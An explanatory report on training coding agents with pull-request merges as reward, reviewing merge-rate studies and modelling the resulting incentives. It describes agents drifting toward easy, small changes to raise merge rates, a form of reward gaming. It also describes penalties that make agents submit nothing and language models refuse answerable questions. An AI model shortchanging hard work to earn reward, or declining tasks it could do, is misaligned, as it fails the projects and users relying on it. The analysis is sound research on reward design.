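# Bias toward small and easy changes when coding agents are rewarded for merges

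## What does it mean to reward a coding agent for merges?

A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs tools and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. It usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a code repository. Someone then either merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the project, or closes it without merging. A company that builds such an agent can often see which happened. Merges look attractive as a training reward because they are easy to record and usually reflect a decision by someone with a stake in the project. But people may merge small or routine changes more often than large or difficult ones, so an agent trained to get merges could learn to prefer small, routine work even when the project needs something else.

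The number of pull requests that could be used for such training has grown very quickly. *Octoverse* (2026), the yearly activity report of GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, reports that over 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17 percent in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the September count at 110 million, about six times the March count. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, explains that GitHub counts only agents it can detect, so the reported share is a minimum. The true share may be well above it. By rough division, pull requests with no detected agent also grew, from around 90 million in March to something like 160 million in September, and it's hard to believe that people working by hand sped up that much in half a year.

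Agents are far less visible in the open-source packages that many others rely on. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined commits (individual saved changes) to these packages and found that agents were listed as the author of 0.41 percent of them in July 2026, almost exactly the same share as a year earlier. Any declared or detectable sign of AI appeared on 5.32 percent. These figures don't contradict the pull request figures, because commits and pull requests are different units and an agent's first draft can end up under a person's name. Still, most agent-started pull requests are probably going to projects other than these core packages.

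### One pull request from start to finish

Suppose a web shop shows the wrong delivery date to customers in Australia, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent works on a copy of the code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs each task in its own cloud sandbox that already holds the user's repository, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*. The agent searches the files, finds the function that computes the date, edits it and runs the tests, perhaps several times. The result is a diff, a list of the lines that the change adds and deletes. If the fix adds 12 lines and deletes 5, its diff size is 17.

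The agent then opens the pull request, with a title and a short description. The repository's tests, a trial build and maybe a style checker run automatically. A person then reviews the change, quite possibly the developer who asked for it. The reviewer can merge the pull request, ask the agent for revisions, make corrections by hand and then merge it, close it, or do nothing and leave it open. Decisions tend to come fast. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, cites a 2014 finding by Gousios and colleagues, long before such agents existed, that projects decide most pull requests within a day.

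### From a merge to a 1

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and then scoring the result with a number called the reward. The model's policy assigns a probability to each possible next step, such as opening a file, changing a line or submitting the work, given everything in its context so far. Each update slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the steps that came before a high reward more probable and those that came before a low reward less probable. The update uses only the number, not the reasons for it, so over many thousands of tasks the policy drifts toward whatever earned reward.

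A merge reward in its simplest form is 1 when someone merges the pull request and 0 when someone closes it unmerged. If the developer merges the delivery-date fix, training makes every step of that run slightly more likely in similar situations. An open pull request has no score yet, so whoever runs the training has to wait, discard it, or set a deadline after which it counts as 0. The average reward is the agent's merge rate, leaving out pull requests that are still open, so training on this reward means pushing up that rate.

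How much does that single digit tell anyone? Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, looked at 9,799 closed and human-reviewed pull requests by five coding agents, all in repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). Reviewers had merged 6,179 of them, a merge rate of 63 percent with open ones excluded. The researchers then read 717 by hand to find out why each had ended as it did:

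| Outcome | What the record showed | Pull requests | Share of that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (reward 0) | Clear failure by the agent | 126 | 35.7% |
| Closed (reward 0) | Workflow reasons, such as a duplicate or inactivity | 110 | 31.2% |
| Closed (reward 0) | No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |
| Merged (reward 1) | No visible revision after feedback | 288 | 79.1% |
| Merged (reward 1) | Agent revised after feedback | 28 | 7.7% |
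| Merged (reward 1) | Reviewer added own commits | 28 | 7.7% |
| Merged (reward 1) | Unclear | 20 | 5.5% |

So a 0 meant demonstrably bad work only about a third of the time. If every silent closure also hid a failure, the share would rise to 69 percent, and agents would still receive almost a third of their 0s for reasons such as a colleague having already fixed the bug. The noise also varies by agent. Workflow reasons explained 45 percent of the closures for Devin, Cognition's agent, and 17 percent for Codex. Peralta and colleagues link this difference partly to the review habits of the repositories where each agent works.

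It is also hard to tell which work earned a reward of 1. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* that several conversations with an agent can feed one pull request, and that users may undo the agent's changes or push their own fixes before merging. Under a plain merge reward, all of the agent's work on that pull request gets the same 1, including work that somebody later overwrote.

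### Goodhart's law

Noise of this kind slows learning, but much of it averages out with enough data, unlike a systematic gap between what earns a merge and what helps the project. Goodhart's law describes the problem with such a gap: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, but the same logic applies to any proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what someone wants.

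Rewarding a coding agent for merges treats a merge as a sign of useful work. When agents aren't trained on merges, a merge is decent evidence of usefulness, because reviewers mostly accept changes they want. But a reviewer may also merge a change because it is short, because it resembles many earlier ones, or because the reviewer is in a hurry and sees nothing alarming. Training on merges reinforces everything about a change that makes a merge more likely, most strongly whatever is easiest for the agent to produce. There is no guarantee that merges remain decent evidence of usefulness after this training.

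Merges were never very strong evidence of code quality. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study that followed 1,210 merged bug fixes and found that a merge is a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

Developers can fairly reply that the usual alternative is also a proxy. Most training for coding agents rewards passing tests, and tests miss much of what reviewers care about. Wang and colleagues trained a critic (a model that scores an agent's work) only on benchmark tasks, where success means passing tests, and then used it to predict which real pull requests people would merge. It scored 0.48 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If test results carry that little information about acceptance, it is easy to see why developers want to train on acceptance itself. Goodhart's law also doesn't specify how much damage a proxy will do. That depends on how strongly the training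 optimizes for merges and which easy routes to a merge are open to the agent.

### Which task, how much, and where

An agent could raise its merge rate without getting better at programming through three choices: which task to take, how much to change, and where to submit. It therefore matters a good deal who makes each choice.

Users pick most tasks today, as the developer with the delivery-date bug did, and a reward can't change a choice the agent doesn't make. It could at most change how the agent handles a task it wouldn't have chosen, for instance by leading it to do only part of the work or hand it back with questions. But an operator can also give an agent a list of open issues and let it choose, and products are moving in that direction. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reports that automations in Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can now learn from their results and propose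 changes for developers to approve. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has experimented with running agents autonomously for weeks at a time. A person may set the goal for such a run, but the agent presumably chooses most of the intermediate tasks. GitHub's headline figures don't separate work that agents chose from work that people assigned, so the share that agents chose is unknown.

The agent, however, nearly always decides how much to change. A user who asks for correct dates rarely says how many lines the fix should take. The agent could add a special case for Australia, or it could repair the way the whole shop handles time zones. Either might satisfy the person who reported the bug, but the special case is quicker to review. If a merge reward affects today's agents, the effect is most likely to appear in the size of their changes.

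Coding agents do not currently seem to confine themselves to tiny edits. Rojas reports that about 87 percent of agent-started pull requests on GitHub change more than one file, compared with 79 percent of those without a detected agent. However, the number of files changed is a poor guide to diff size, since renaming one function can change a single line in each of twenty files. It is also unknown whether merges played any part in training the agents behind those pull requests, so the comparison can't show what a merge reward would do.

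The user mostly decides where the agent submits, since the task comes with a repository. Copilot can now work across several repositories in parallel, but that doesn't let it choose which ones. Only an agent allowed to choose among public projects could favor those that merge readily. But the company training the agent decides whose pull requests count. If most of its data comes from projects that merge nearly everything, the policy will adapt to their standards even though the agent never chose a repository.

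### What is public about training on merges

A search found no published training run that uses merges as its reward. Someone may still have done this, since companies seldom describe their rewards in full.

Some descriptions of training leave it unclear whether merges were rewarded. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it used reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks to make codex-1, the model behind the first Codex, produce code that "closely mirrors human style and PR [pull request] preferences". That wording would fit a reward based on merges, but it would equally fit ratings by paid reviewers or a scoring model trained on old pull requests. Cursor has been more open about learning from its users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe updating its Composer model from users' responses as often as every five hours, but the signals they name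 do not include merges.

In the research literature, rewards mostly come from sources other than merges. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 50 papers and sorts the reward signals into five types: execution (whether the code compiles and passes tests), similarity to a reference answer, retrieval quality, test coverage, and learned preference. A merge reward would fit loosely under preference, but it has no category of its own. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes an older line of work in which Joshi and Kahani used reinforcement learning to predict whether a pull request would succeed. Their model was rewarded for predicting the outcome correctly, whether or not the pull request was merged.

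Another approach is to imitate the maintainer's judgment instead of waiting for it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 150 tasks designed to assess whether a maintainer would merge the result. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and criteria, and tests and rubrics are used for grading, so nothing is actually merged. Cognition, which made the benchmark, says in *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) that it has applied the same principles of good engineering to training. If a developer used a simulated maintainer as a reward, the task and repository would be fixed in advance, leaving only the choice of how much to change. FrontierCode's criteria include "scope discipline", which could also favour smaller changes.

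The closest public case is the critic by Wang and colleagues at OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, and Carnegie Mellon University. They split 38,241 real conversations between users and agents into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent says it is finished. Only 6 percent of the segments could be tied to a pull request with a known outcome. Wang and colleagues trained some critics on those outcomes and others on code survival, the share of a segment's lines still present in the final merged diff. They say the critic could serve as a reward model for reinforcement learning, but in their own experiments they use it to pick the best of several attempts, to stop early once an attempt looks good, and to select training examples.

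One of those experiments did change an agent's weights based on real outcomes. Wang and colleagues trained an open-weight coding model to imitate the 3,673 segments whose code had survived completely and had therefore been merged. The model's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real bug reports, rose from 46.6 to 50.4 percent, while training on the same number of randomly chosen segments gave no improvement. Like reinforcement learning, though more gently, imitation moves the policy toward whatever the successes have in common. A five-line change is more likely to survive whole than a 500-line one, so the selection probably leaned toward small changes. The comparison covers only solve rates, so it doesn't show whether the retrained model wrote smaller changes.

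## Are small and easy changes merged more often, and is size the reason?

Maintainers merge coding agents' small changes somewhat more often than their large ones, and documentation changes far more often than performance work. Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests by five agents: Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analysed AIDev's 33,596 pull requests to projects with more than 100 stars. Maintainers had merged 71.5 percent of them, with open ones counted as not merged.

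Documentation changes were merged most often, at 84 percent, compared with 64 percent for bug fixes and 55 percent for performance improvements. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower sample from the same collection, limited to 7,156 closed pull requests that each had a review or comment from someone other than the creator. In that sample, chores (routine upkeep) had the highest merge rate, at 84.0 percent, and performance work again had the lowest, at 55.4 percent.

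| Task | Merge rate in Ehsani and colleagues, open ones counted | Merge rate in Pinna and colleagues, closed and reviewed ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 84% | 82.1% |
| Chores | about 69% | 84.0% |
| Tests | about 79% | 61.5% |
| New features | about 71% | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 64% | 66.0% |
| Performance | 55% | 55.4% |

The approximate figures combine the rates that Ehsani and colleagues give for each agent. Chores and tests swap ranks between the columns, so the ranking of tasks depends a good deal on which pull requests a study includes. Codex wrote 86 percent of the test pull requests in the first column. Maintainers merged 84 percent of those, but only 59.6 percent of the Codex tests in the reviewed sample. Most likely, many of Codex's tests were merged without comments from anyone except the person who requested them, and the second sample excludes those.

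Pinna and colleagues suggest that documentation changes may be merged at a high rate because agents are better at well-structured work, or because reviewers hold documentation to a lower standard. The reward for a merge is the same in either case.

### How big is the size difference?

Ehsani and colleagues compared the diff sizes of merged and unmerged pull requests using Cliff's delta. For a randomly chosen merged pull request and a randomly chosen unmerged one, Cliff's delta is the probability that the merged one is larger minus the probability that it is smaller. It ranges from −1, where every merged change is smaller than every unmerged one, to 1. A value of 0 means that neither group tends to be larger.

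The delta for lines changed was −0.17. Leaving ties aside, if each merged change is paired with an unmerged one, the merged change was smaller in 58 or 59 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 by chance. The delta for the number of files was −0.10, or about 55 pairs out of 100. Both tendencies are weak, with many large changes merged and many small ones left unmerged.

One sentence in the same paper makes size look far more important than this. It puts the cost of each additional line at roughly 1 percent of the odds of a merge. (The odds are the chance of a merge divided by the chance of no merge, so a merge rate of 71.5 percent means odds of about 2.5 to 1.) If that were right, 100 lines would cut the odds by 63 percent and 1,000 lines would make a merge practically impossible. But the coefficient in the paper's regression is −2.8e-06 per line, and for 1,000 lines that gives

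exp(−0.0000028 × 1,000) ≈ 0.997

An odds ratio of 0.999997 per added line means that 1,000 additional lines lower the odds of a merge by about 0.3 percent. That lowers a merge rate of 71.5 percent by less than 0.1 percentage points. The mistaken figure seems to come from the results table, which shows the odds ratio as 99 percent.

The tiny coefficient isn't good evidence that size is irrelevant, either. The regression assumes that 1,000 extra lines have the same effect on a 10-line change as on a 50,000-line one, so a few enormous diffs, perhaps full of generated files, can flatten the slope. It also holds the number of files and failed checks fixed. If large changes go unmerged because they fail more checks, the coefficient on size leaves out that effect.

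*The Dose Makes the Agent* (Destefanis, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) examines size more directly, treating it like the dose of a drug and looking at how the probability of a merge responds. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), the study found that larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent. The result for each agent matters because a pooled relation could have come from differences between agents, for example if the agent with the best code also wrote the shortest diffs.

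Some additional lines don't seem to make a merge less likely, though. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, found that pull requests with tests tend to be larger and take longer to complete than those without, yet merge at largely similar rates. Perhaps the tests reassure reviewers enough to offset the extra reading, or perhaps reviewers mind long test files less than long changes to the product.

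Slow decisions on large changes could also account for an unknown part of the size difference (−0.17). *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) cautions that merge status in an archived dataset is a snapshot and may change afterwards. If decisions on large changes take longer, more of those changes will still be open at the snapshot, and Ehsani and colleagues count open changes as not merged.

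### Newer studies are less tidy

All of these AIDev figures describe old agents. The data stop on August 1, 2025, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), and agents have improved a great deal since. Studies published in the second half of 2026 use somewhat more recent data, and their results don't all agree.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 489 Python projects up to November 2025. Excluding open ones, maintainers merged 77 percent of the 9,428 agent pull requests. The paper uses a clustering method to group the pull requests by topic. Typo corrections, documentation, dependency updates and license changes were merged at high rates, while new functions, model evaluation and code that connects a project to a language model were merged less often. These results fit the idea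 that easy changes are merged more often.

Changes to JSON templates (structured configuration files) are often tiny, yet they were among the least likely to be merged, which size does not explain well. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that reviewers hesitate because a small mistake in a template can break everything that relies on it. If so, reviewers are reacting to risk, which the number of lines indicates only roughly.

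The largest of the newer studies has the most awkward results for a simple story about size. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that change infrastructure code, the files that configure servers, networks and access rights in the cloud. They separated agents that work under their own name from "silent" agents, whose involvement shows only in traces inside the commits, usually because a developer opened the pull request. They also separated out older automation bots, which mostly update version numbers. The merge rates below apparently count open pull requests as unmerged:

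| Author | Median lines changed | Merge rate | Difference from people in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71 | 78.9% | n/a |
| Automation bots | 26 | 51.8% | −29.9 points |
| Silent agents | 302 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agents | 247 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

The bots had by far the lowest merge rate even though they made by far the smallest changes, and the silent agents had the highest rate with the largest changes. The bots' low rate has a mundane explanation, since about 70 percent of their refused pull requests had been replaced by a newer version of the same update. Still, an author can submit only small, routine changes and have almost half of them go unmerged.

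The type of task mattered less here, too. For every type, maintainers merged between 85 and 92 percent of the decided pull requests that people had written. They merged restructuring of existing code more often (91.2 percent) than formatting changes (85.4 percent), although Barrak and colleagues treat their labels for both types as tentative. Silent agents' pull requests were merged about as often as people's when they created new infrastructure, but 11.6 percentage points less often when they upgraded versions, which is among the most routine work. The researchers closely read ten of the agents' refused upgrades and found that automation had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced three.

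In the table's last column, the silent agents go from leading people by 8.5 points to trailing them by 4. Part of this shift comes from adjusting for diff size, tool and month, but most comes from comparing pull requests within the same repository. A made-up example shows how the choice of repositories can produce a difference unrelated to the changes themselves.

### How two repositories can fake a size effect

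Suppose there are only two repositories, and a change's size doesn't affect its chance of being merged in either. The first merges 90 percent of all changes and receives 80 small ones and 20 large ones. The second merges 40 percent and receives 20 small ones and 80 large ones.

| | Small changes merged | Large changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient repository | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
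| Strict repository | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Both together | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

In the bottom row, large changes are merged 30 points less often because the repository affects both the size of changes and whether they are merged. Statisticians call this confounding, when a third factor makes two things look connected. An agent working in the strict repository could cut every diff in half and would still see 40 percent of its changes merged.

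Confounding can also hide a real effect. If the two workloads were swapped, so that the lenient repository got most of the large changes, the bottom row would reverse, with large changes merging at 80 percent and small ones at 50. Even if reviewers in both repositories penalised large changes a little, large changes would still have the higher pooled merge rate.

The infrastructure data look more like this second case. Silent agents, which make large diffs, work mostly in repositories that have higher merge rates for everyone. People's own pull requests merge at 86.2 percent in repositories where silent agents are active and at 75.6 percent elsewhere. Because the comparison is between authors, it can't show the effect of size. But it does show that large changes are sometimes concentrated in repositories with high merge rates, so the weak size difference in AIDev could understate the effect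 of size as easily as overstate it.

### Comparing like with like

Of the possible confounders, the agent is the easiest to control for. In the data of Ehsani and colleagues, maintainers merged 82.6 percent of Codex's pull requests but only 43.0 percent of Copilot's, with open pull requests included in both totals. Copilot wrote 15 percent of all pull requests but 25 percent of the bug fixes, which lowers the merge rate for bug fixes regardless of their difficulty. Comparing tasks within each agent removes this problem, and documentation is still merged more often than bug fixes for all five, by 10 percentage points for Codex, 6 for Cursor, 18 for Claude Code, 19 for Copilot and 28 for Devin. Weighted by each agent's number of pull requests, the average gap is about 14 points, compared with 20 in the pooled data, so controlling for the agent shrinks the gap by less than a third.

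Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor, which is fair for most tasks but not for bug fixes. In their sample, maintainers merged 83.0 percent of Codex's fixes and 45.6 percent of Devin's. That 37-point gap between the two agents is wider than the 29-point gap between the task types with the highest and lowest merge rates.

Differences between repositories are harder to account for, because most of these studies pool thousands of repositories. Pinna and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model repository effects. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each repository its own base rate. In projects with at least two agent pull requests, maintainers merged 91 percent of Codex's closed pull requests and 79 percent of Claude Code's. The model's estimates for a typical repository were 73.5 percent for Codex and 84.3 percent for Claude Code. The difference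 between those two estimates could be chance, but the 17-point drop for Codex suggests that much of its work went to projects that merge nearly everything it submits.

Of these studies, *Merged, Not Measured*, which examines performance fixes, best isolates the effect of size. Size remained a significant predictor of the outcome in a model that also included the agent and the repository's earlier merge rate for agent pull requests. This is some evidence that lenient repositories don't fully explain the link between size and merging. But performance fixes are a narrow type of task, and a past merge rate captures only part of how a repository treats its contributors.

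The infrastructure study, however, offers weak evidence against a heavy penalty on size. Barrak and colleagues found that silent agents led people by 8.5 points before any adjustment and by 6.2 points after adjusting for diff size, tool and month. The agents' diffs were about four times as large, so if large diffs were a serious handicap, the adjustment should have widened the lead. The evidence is weak because adjusting for month or tool may have narrowed the lead while adjusting for size widened it.

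Even a perfect control for agent, repository and type of task would leave differences between individual tasks. A bug that takes 500 lines to fix is usually harder than one that takes 5, and the agent is more likely to get it wrong. A useful study would compare a short and a long version of the same fix, choosing at random which one the maintainers see. The studies above all observed pull requests without this kind of random assignment.

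### Why would anyone turn down a change for being large?

The most obvious reason large changes might be merged less often is that they take longer to read. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests, and one of them drew the complaint "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Such comments were rare. The researchers classified this pull request as an unwanted feature, a category of 24 that also includes changes the project had no use for. Another 228 were closed without any meaningful human response. Some of those may have been too long for anyone to want to start reviewing, but without a response we can't tell.

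Many agent pull requests are merged too soon after opening for anyone to have read them carefully in that time. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7 percent of merged agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset were merged within six minutes of being opened. The share was 80 percent among those with no review or comment. For those with a review or comment, the median time to merge was 2.2 hours. Bots may have made some of the fast merges. In other cases, the developer had perhaps already read the diff in the agent's own interface and opened the pull request only once satisfied. If developers discard large changes at that earlier stage, those changes won't appear in the pull request data, and the true penalty on size will be larger than the measured one.

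Reading effort can even help a large change get merged, because a tired reviewer may skim a long diff and approve it instead of rejecting it. Farrag cites a 2015 study at Microsoft by Bosu and colleagues, in which the share of useful review comments fell as changes touched more files. It is unknown whether tired reviewers more often reject agents' long pull requests or skim and approve them.

Merge conflicts are a more mechanical reason. A conflict arises when two changes edit the same lines and the version control software can't combine them, so someone has to do it by hand. Each additional place a change touches adds another chance of a conflict. If that chance is an independent 1 percent per place, a change that touches 5 places has about a 5 percent chance of a conflict, and one that touches 50 places has about a 40 percent chance. Large changes that stay open longer also give other people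 more time to edit the same code.

Agents do often work side by side. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 40.2 percent of the 2,807 repositories in their AIDev sample had agent pull requests open at the same time. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merges of agent pull requests on a large scale and found conflicts in about 28 percent of them. They attribute Codex's high conflict rate partly to its larger diffs. The conflict rates can be set beside the merge rates that Ehsani and colleagues report, with open pull requests counted:

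| Agent | Conflict rate | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 15.4% | 43.0% |
| Cursor | 22.8% | 65.2% |
| Devin | 26.4% | 53.8% |
| Codex | 32.3% | 82.6% |

The agent with the most conflicts also has the highest merge rate, and the agent with the fewest has the lowest. Conflicts surely don't help changes get merged. People probably put up with them when they want the change, and other differences between the agents and their users probably affect merge rates far more. If size affected merging only through conflicts, its effect would probably be modest.

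Failed checks are the best supported of the three reasons. In the data of Ehsani and colleagues, they separated merged from unmerged pull requests better than size did, with a Cliff's delta of −0.24. Each additional failed check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15 percent, which would reduce a 71.5 percent chance of merging to about 68 percent. Failed builds or tests were also the main reason for 99 of the 600 sampled rejections. A change that touches more code has more ways to break a test, so it seems very likely that size affects merging partly through failed checks, but how much of the size difference between merged and unmerged pull requests this explains is unknown.

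Each of the three reasons would encourage different behaviour. If failed checks are the problem, an agent can get a large change merged by running the tests and repairing what it broke, as its users would want. It can reduce conflicts by starting from the latest version of the code. Reading effort is the only one of the three that gives an agent a reason to shorten a change that is already correct, tested and up to date.

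### What would an agent gain from a smaller diff?

An agent rewarded for real merges gains from shrinking its diff only if the smaller diff changes someone's decision to merge. In the example with two repositories, it never does. Small and large changes in the strict repository would score equally in training, so the agent would not be pushed toward small ones, despite the 30-point gap in the pooled data. A correlation between size and merging in pull request data is therefore not enough to predict what an agent would learn from a merge reward.

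A spurious correlation between size and merging can become a real incentive, however, if a company trains a scoring model on past merges, as Wang and colleagues did with their critic, instead of waiting for new changes to be merged. In the example, a scoring model that sees the diff but not the repository would learn to score small changes 0.8 and large ones 0.5. An agent trained on those scores would gain 0.3 by making small changes, even though no maintainer cares about size.

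Differences in task type create a different incentive from differences in size. Suppose reviewers don't mind long changes, and small changes merge more often only because documentation is both short and easy to get accepted. An agent with an assigned task would then gain nothing by trimming its work, but an agent that picks its own tasks would gain by picking documentation. The 14-point gap that remains after comparing each agent with itself gives a rough idea of how much. Such an agent could shift a lot of its work to documentation, which made up only 12 percent of agents' pull requests according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*. New features and bug fixes together made up two thirds.

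## How would a merge reward create a preference for easy work?

Suppose an agent can either correct a page of documentation, which takes 5 minutes and is worth 1 unit to the project, or speed up a slow part of the program, which takes an hour and is worth 30 units. These times and values are invented, but the chances of a merge are averages from Ehsani and colleagues, with open pull requests counted as not merged.

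| | Documentation | Performance fix |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a merge | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Minutes per attempt (invented) | 5 | 60 |
| Value if merged (invented) | 1 | 30 |
| Merges per hour | 12 × 0.84 = 10.08 | 0.55 |
| Value per hour | 10.08 | 0.55 × 30 = 16.5 |

An hour of documentation work produces 18 times as many merges as an hour of performance work, but the performance work is worth 64 percent more to the project. An agent rewarded for each merge therefore gets the most reward by spending the whole hour on documentation.

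The conflict depends on the values invented for the example. An hour of either kind of work is equally valuable when a performance fix is worth about 18.3 units. If a fix were worth only 10, documentation would be the better use of an hour, and the merge reward would correctly favor it. The example also assumes that every correction is worth the same. In a real project, the twelfth correction in an hour is probably worth less than the first, but it earns the same reward if someone merges it.

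### How training builds the preference

A very simple policy is enough to show the learning step. Give each option a score, θ1 for documentation and θ2 for the performance fix, and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π1 = exp(θ1) / (exp(θ1) + exp(θ2)), and π2 = 1 − π1

π1 is the probability that the agent picks documentation, and π2 is the probability that it picks the performance fix. Equal scores give each option a probability of one half. The chance of a merge is p1 = 0.84 for documentation and p2 = 0.55 for the performance fix. Under a plain merge reward, these are also the average rewards of the two options.

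Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, set out how training changes such scores. Each score moves by the option's probability times the difference between that option's reward and the policy's average reward, all multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 1, the score for documentation changes by

π1 × (p1 − (π1 × p1 + π2 × p2)) = π1 × π2 × (p1 − p2)

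The score for the performance fix falls by the same amount, so each step widens the gap between the scores by

2 × π1 × π2 × (p1 − p2)

That gap is the log-odds of picking documentation, the natural logarithm of π1 / π2. If both choices start at 50 percent, the first step adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145 to the log-odds, which raises the probability of documentation to 53.6 percent. The probability reaches 78 percent after 10 steps, passes 90 percent after 23, and reaches 99 percent after roughly 185. The growth slows because π1 × π2 shrinks as documentation becomes more likely, a pattern that *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) also describes.

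The final result matters more than the step counts, since real training uses much smaller steps and noisy samples of merges. Mei and colleagues prove that when all options start out equally likely, the probability of the option with the highest reward only rises, and it approaches 1. So with enough training, a 29-point difference in merge rates produces an agent that does almost nothing but documentation. A 2-point difference would have the same result but take about 15 times as long.

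Developers can stop the drift partway by adding an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping choices varied. The odds in favour of documentation then settle at exp((p1 − p2) / τ), where τ is the weight on the bonus. With a weight of 0.1, the agent eventually picks documentation 95 percent of the time, and with a weight of 1, only 57 percent. But the heavier bonus also weakens everything useful that the agent learns from the reward.

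The preference can develop without any intent to game the reward, because runs that begin with documentation end in a reward more often. The agent needn't know what a merge is or notice that documentation gets merged more often, so its reasoning might show no trace of a plan. The formula also doesn't include value or time, so the push toward documentation would be just as strong if the performance fix were worth 30,000 units. A baseline, the reward expected on a task, would change the push only if it differed between documentation and performance work.

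The derivation relies on a model of incentives that is simpler than a real coding agent. Mei and colleagues study policies with a separate score for every option. A language model doesn't store its preferences this way, so an update that makes it favour documentation in one repository may change its behaviour in other repositories or on quite different tasks.

### Paying per merge, per attempt or with a penalty

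One way to reward merges is to let the agent work for a fixed time and count its merges. Documentation then earns 10.08, compared with 0.55 for the performance fix. Another is to score each attempt separately, which makes the average reward the merge rate. The time an attempt takes then doesn't affect the reward, and documentation earns 0.84 to the performance fix's 0.55. Scoring each attempt is probably closer to how most coding agents are trained today, while counting merges would suit an agent that works through a backlog for days. Both rewards favor easy work, but the per-attempt reward favors it less.

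The effect of rewarding merge rate also depends on how skipped tasks are counted. An agent that attempts ten documentation changes and ten performance fixes can expect 13.9 merges out of 20, a rate of 69.5 percent. If skipped tasks are left out of the count, the agent can raise its rate to 84 percent by skipping every performance fix. If a skipped task scores 0 instead, skipping never raises the expected score, because even a 1 percent chance of a merge adds 0.01.

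The developer might also subtract something when a maintainer closes a pull request, to discourage the agent from flooding reviewers with poor work. Let a merge earn 1, a closure cost λ, and submitting nothing earn 0. If p is the chance of a merge and every unmerged pull request ends in a closure, the expected reward for submitting is

p − λ × (1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). In the example:

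| Penalty for a closure (λ) | Documentation | Performance fix | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.55 | Documentation |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.10 | Documentation |
| 2 | 0.52 | −0.35 | Documentation |
| 6 | −0.12 | −2.15 | Submit nothing |

Once the penalty λ exceeds about 1.22, the agent does better by submitting nothing than by submitting a performance fix. Above 5.25, submitting nothing is its best option. Even a small penalty strengthens the preference for documentation. The difference in expected reward between the two tasks is (1 + λ) × 0.29, so a penalty of 1 doubles it.

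An agent is sometimes right to hold back a pull request, since closing a bad one takes a reviewer's time. But the penalty sets the same minimum chance of success for every task. A 55 percent chance of success may well justify risking a wasted review for a change worth 30 units, but it may not for a typo fix.

Researchers have trained language models on this kind of reward, though to answer factual questions instead of writing code. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses points and "I don't know" earns 0. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, setting the penalty to 1 implies that a model should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 0.5, however hard or easy its questions are overall. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared this reward with a plain 1 or 0 on a set of real search questions:

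| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1 or 0 | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with penalty | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 1 or 0 | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with penalty | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |

The penalty removed most wrong answers but also many correct ones. Gao and colleagues trace this to early training, when many sets of sampled answers contain only wrong answers and refusals. In such a set, a refusal always scores higher than a wrong answer, so the model learns to refuse before it learns which questions it could answer.

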